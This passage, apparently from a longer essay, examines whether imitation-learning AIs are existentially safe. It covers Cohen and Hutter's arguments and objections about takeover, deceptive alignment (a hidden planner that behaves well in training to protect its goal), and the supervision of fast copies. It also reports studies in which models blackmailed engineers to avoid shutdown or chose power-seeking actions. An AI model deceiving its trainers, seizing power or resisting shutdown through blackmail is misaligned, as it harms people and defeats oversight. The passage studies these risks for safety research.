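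Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but he had in mind a neural network, which doesn't evaluate every hypothesis. He suggested that networks learn partly through sudden general insights and partly by memorising cases that don't fit. A network might therefore learn to plan first and learn the human limits and shortcuts later, leaving "a dangerous window of time" in between.

That period is dangerous only if the network acts during it or if training stops before it ends. Plain behavioural cloning avoids the first problem, but DAgger lets partly trained clones act. If a particular limit seldom shows up in the records, the network might never learn it. Krueger mentions restricting the family of models to exclude anything like planning, but this would presumably also make the model a worse copy of people who plan.

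In his debate with Wei Dai, Cohen also argued that moderate errors about human values are not very dangerous in an imitator. Modelling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, and he didn't think smaller errors would end the world. He added that an imitator is unlikely to represent how its values differ from people's, because it would need an accurate model of human values to do so, and it could then use that model to make its predictions.

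### Why a takeover would be bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter develop this position in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (preprint 2024; AI Magazine, 2025). By "existentially safe" they mean unlikely to cause human extinction, so a system that is safe in this sense could still cause smaller disasters. Their main argument is that an AI that took control of humanity and then let it die out would be a conspicuously poor copy of any human. They then restate six opposing arguments in their own words and reply to them.

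Krueger's argument, as reported, goes roughly as follows. A learner observes people doing some task well, and the simplest description of their behavior is that they do the task optimally. When the learner has to do the task itself, it acts optimally, which means first taking control of everything that might interfere.

Cohen and Hutter answer that nobody has ever done anything optimally in this sense. A writer who agonises over a sentence for hours is working very hard, but she is easy to tell apart from someone who seizes the world's resources to make sure the sentence is good. They think the argument switches between two ideas of competence, working conscientiously and taking over the world. Only the first resembles the behaviour in the records.

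They also point out that a predictor has to explain all of its data. Everything people did in a few contexts might happen to be optimal, but a model that treats people as perfect planners only in those contexts would be more complicated than one that treats them as human everywhere. If the two kinds of planning have such similar descriptions that a small error could lead a network to learn the wrong one, they expect training to correct the error.

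This last reply holds only if the data show the difference between a person and an unlimited planner. Training corrects a network when its predictions are wrong, and a network that predicts what an unlimited planner would do is wrong only where a person's limits affected what she did.

### A planner inside the copy

Two of the six arguments concern a part of the imitator that might pursue its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to reason that way. The fear is that such a part would conclude that controlling humans is the best way to reach its goals.

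Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A reasoning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what each action does, and returns a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers, the plan might involve sending emails and paying suppliers from a bank account. While the plan is only stored in the computer's memory, no emails go out and no money moves. The routine would be dangerous in itself only if the actions it planned with were writing values into that computer's own memory, and imitating a person never requires that kind of planning.

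If a designer connects the imitator to a real email account, its plans will have real effects. They should be the plans that the person it imitates would have made with the same account, so the risk again depends on how accurate the copy is.

The other argument, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because doing so serves a hidden goal. Applied to an imitator, the argument has four steps.

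1. Training produces a network that contains a planner with some goal of its own.
2. The planner correctly represents that it is part of a network in training, and that inaccurate imitation would lead training to alter it.
3. During training it therefore lets the network predict human behaviour accurately, which protects its goal from change.
4. Once training ends, it uses the network's outputs to pursue that goal.

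A deceptively aligned network would score as well on the training data as an honest imitator. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues were writing about reinforcement learning and claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen.

They doubt that a planner inside an imitator would come to represent its situation so completely. Training keeps the planner only if it helps predict what people do. To do that, it needs to model how its choices affect the current prediction, but not what happens to the network afterwards. A planner that also models its own future would therefore be more complicated for training to produce than the argument assumes.

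They also argue that the planner couldn't protect itself. Another part of the network must be computing what a person would do, and during training the planner only approves that part's answer every time. A fixed "yes" would do the same job more simply, and the planner's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as recognising exceptions to a general rule. The planner can't resist being replaced, because it has to approve every answer to stay hidden and so can't vary its output to steer the updates.

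This argument is harder to make if the same parameters do both the planning and the prediction. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If it is then trained only on pictures, it will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists. They expect a planner that never does anything useful to fade in the same way, but admit that this is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

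Their argument also indicates the direction of the change, but not how fast it would happen. If approving every answer barely reduces the network's accuracy, the pressure to remove the planner may be very weak, and training could end before the planner is removed.

Cohen and Hutter reply to three further arguments.

- **Attention director.** Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about might seize resources in order to predict better, but Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest model of its own effects stops there.
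- **Cartesian demon.** Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful errors at a crucial moment, but Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings make the explanation more complicated without explaining the data any better.
- **Character destiny.** A 2022 story by Gwern Branwen imagines an AI that comes to see itself as the superintelligence in a tale about a takeover and acts the part, but Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work in the real world.

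### Situations that no record covers

In the calculation about the clerk's limits, each decision was evidence for the correct description because the two descriptions made different predictions about it. Where their predictions match, her decisions leave the odds unchanged, and the simpler description stays 10^18 times as likely. An unlimited planner with only a clerk's powers might also spend its days deciding refunds, since it could do little else. Cohen can answer that such a planner would at least try to gain more power, and that the clerk's records would contain no such attempts. This answer is more convincing the more chances she had to try.

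Similar doubts came up when Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. A commenter called Matthew agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but thought the main argument for it was weak. He objected that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to, which doesn't show what people would do if they could. There is "zero data" on that situation, so a faithful copy with the power to take control might well use it.

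Another reader defended the paper by arguing that people benefit less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so someone given $10 million would have little reason to take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The reader added that people tend to gain power gradually, and a good copy would do the same. Matthew replied that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want $10 trillion without others' broad consent, if they could really get and spend it.

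Both were fairly confident that hardly anyone would choose human extinction, so Matthew's objection weakens the claim that a copy wouldn't take control more than the claim that it wouldn't let everyone die. A copy that became a dictator and kept its subjects alive would be compatible with the paper's conclusion, though few people would call it safe. Matthew himself thinks imitators are safe because he doubts imitation would make them very powerful, but he calls it unsound to rely on that in the long run.

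Cohen and colleagues proved that even an ideal imitator gives some weight to hypotheses like the one in which the clerk changes her rules at the first power cut. Because the weight is small, an imitator that acts directly will rarely follow them. Training gives a neural network a single set of parameters, not an explicit weighting of hypotheses. If those parameters produce the wrong behaviour after a power cut, the network may behave wrongly every time.

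Another reader of Krueger's post suggested using a distinguisher, as in adversarial training. It wouldn't need to be very clever to recognise that a particular person would never seize an AI laboratory by force, even if no record covered the situation. To catch subtler plans, it would need access to the copy's internal states. The reader thought that noticing a harmful plan there should be no harder than inventing it, so a distinguisher at least as capable as the copy ought to succeed. Krueger didn't expect anyone to have a distinguisher that good by the time people needed it.

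The main argument also assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well. "Advanced" could mean good at predicting people or good at planning, and a system might become dangerously good at planning before it could predict human restraint accurately. Cohen and Hutter find it odd to imagine an AI clever enough to take over the world that can't tell human plans from optimal ones. This is a good reply if telling them apart reduces the training loss, as it does for the many everyday decisions in which people take shortcuts. It is less reassuring about restraint that people rarely need to show, because errors in predicting it barely increase the training loss.

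### A faithful copy of a fallible person

Better imitation reduces these risks, but it doesn't remove whatever is unsafe about the person. Wei Dai worries that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that copies of them wouldn't be either. The clerk may be honest at a refund desk and still not be someone who should control a bank. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for an imitator that asks for help, but it doesn't cover this problem because it compares the imitator with what the person would have done.

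Supporters of imitation see a large benefit in running copies quickly. One argued online that a faithful simulation of a person could do research on AI safety and would run faster as computers improved. But a copy used this way would be in a situation no human has ever been in.

Suppose someone offers the clerk a bribe once a year, and she accepts one in 10,000. There is a 99.6% chance that she never takes one in a 40-year career, and her employer would reasonably call her incorruptible. If the shop's owners run 1,000 copies of her at 100 times human speed, and each copy is offered one bribe per year of experience, the copies will do 100,000 years of work in a year and accept about ten bribes. The copies are no worse than she is, but watching her for her whole career would almost certainly not have revealed the flaw.

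Copies of one person also fail in the same ways. A swindler who finds a story that persuades one copy can use it on all of them, and a copy that checks another's work will tend to miss the mistakes the other made. A company with 1,000 different clerks has some protection against this, although it is also more likely to employ someone dishonest.

Cohen told Dai that operators could manage such copies as an employer manages staff, by giving them incentives and tasks that humans can do. He also said that a copy would have to be very unlike a person to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. This seems reasonable for a few copies working at human speed. But if a copy runs 100 times faster, a manager who takes a day to answer a question leaves it unsupervised for the equivalent of 100 days, and no employer has experience of managing staff like that.

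### What current AI agents show about imitators

AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, have misbehaved in tests. This is only weak evidence that imitators are unsafe, because companies train agents well beyond predicting human text, often by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators and consider powerful reinforcement learning agents with long-term plans a serious danger. An agent's good behaviour wouldn't show much about imitators either, because Binz and colleagues found that models behaved less like humans after post-training.

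Anthropic's researchers have traced one kind of misbehaviour to what a model learned from predicting text. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why Claude 4 did this: its training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such acts, other training might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps. The paper concludes that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar scenario with tools the model fell back on what it had learned from text. It treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked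 to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company is quoted as saying that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse", but wasn't making it better either.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this explanation by training a base model on made-up stories about AIs that behave admirably, and then on general chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories. With a larger set that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The first comparison used no reinforcement learning, so it comes closer to testing a pure imitator than most studies of agents do. But the transcripts showed an AI assistant at work, so the model learned to imitate an assistant, not a person. The improvement also doesn't prove that stories about evil AIs caused the original behaviour, because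 training can correct a behaviour without reversing its cause.

Another of their experiments bears on whether copying someone's choices is enough. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced temptations much like those in the tests and resisted every one. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples were more likely to include the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Including reasons evidently made the training carry over better, whether or not those reasons described how the model later made decisions.

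In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that differed mainly in its content about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

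| Training text | Questions drawn from articles | Questions drawn from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered scenarios like those in the article questions but not the textbook ones, so the 6% reflects more than memorised answers. A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the 45% is less alarming than it looks. The differences persisted after post-training. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

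These results weaken part of Cohen and Hutter's reply to the character argument. They thought an imitator would take itself for an AI in a story only if someone deliberately set that up. Yet developers routinely tell their models that they are AI assistants, and much of what people have written about AI assistants is fiction or warnings. The rest of the reply is stronger. Human authors can't write a workable plan for conquering the world, so a model that imitates their stories is unlikely to produce one. But they can write an effective blackmail letter, and a model with an email account could send it.

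For a baseline agent, a fairly simple remedy may be to ask the model to continue a particular person's records instead of asking what an AI would do. Neither study tried this. Tice and colleagues' base models only chose between written options, while the models in Kutasov and colleagues' tests could use tools but had learned to act as assistants. A closer test would give a base model the clerk's records and a set of tools, and let it act as her in a situation where she could do serious harm. Researchers would still have to find out what she would have done.
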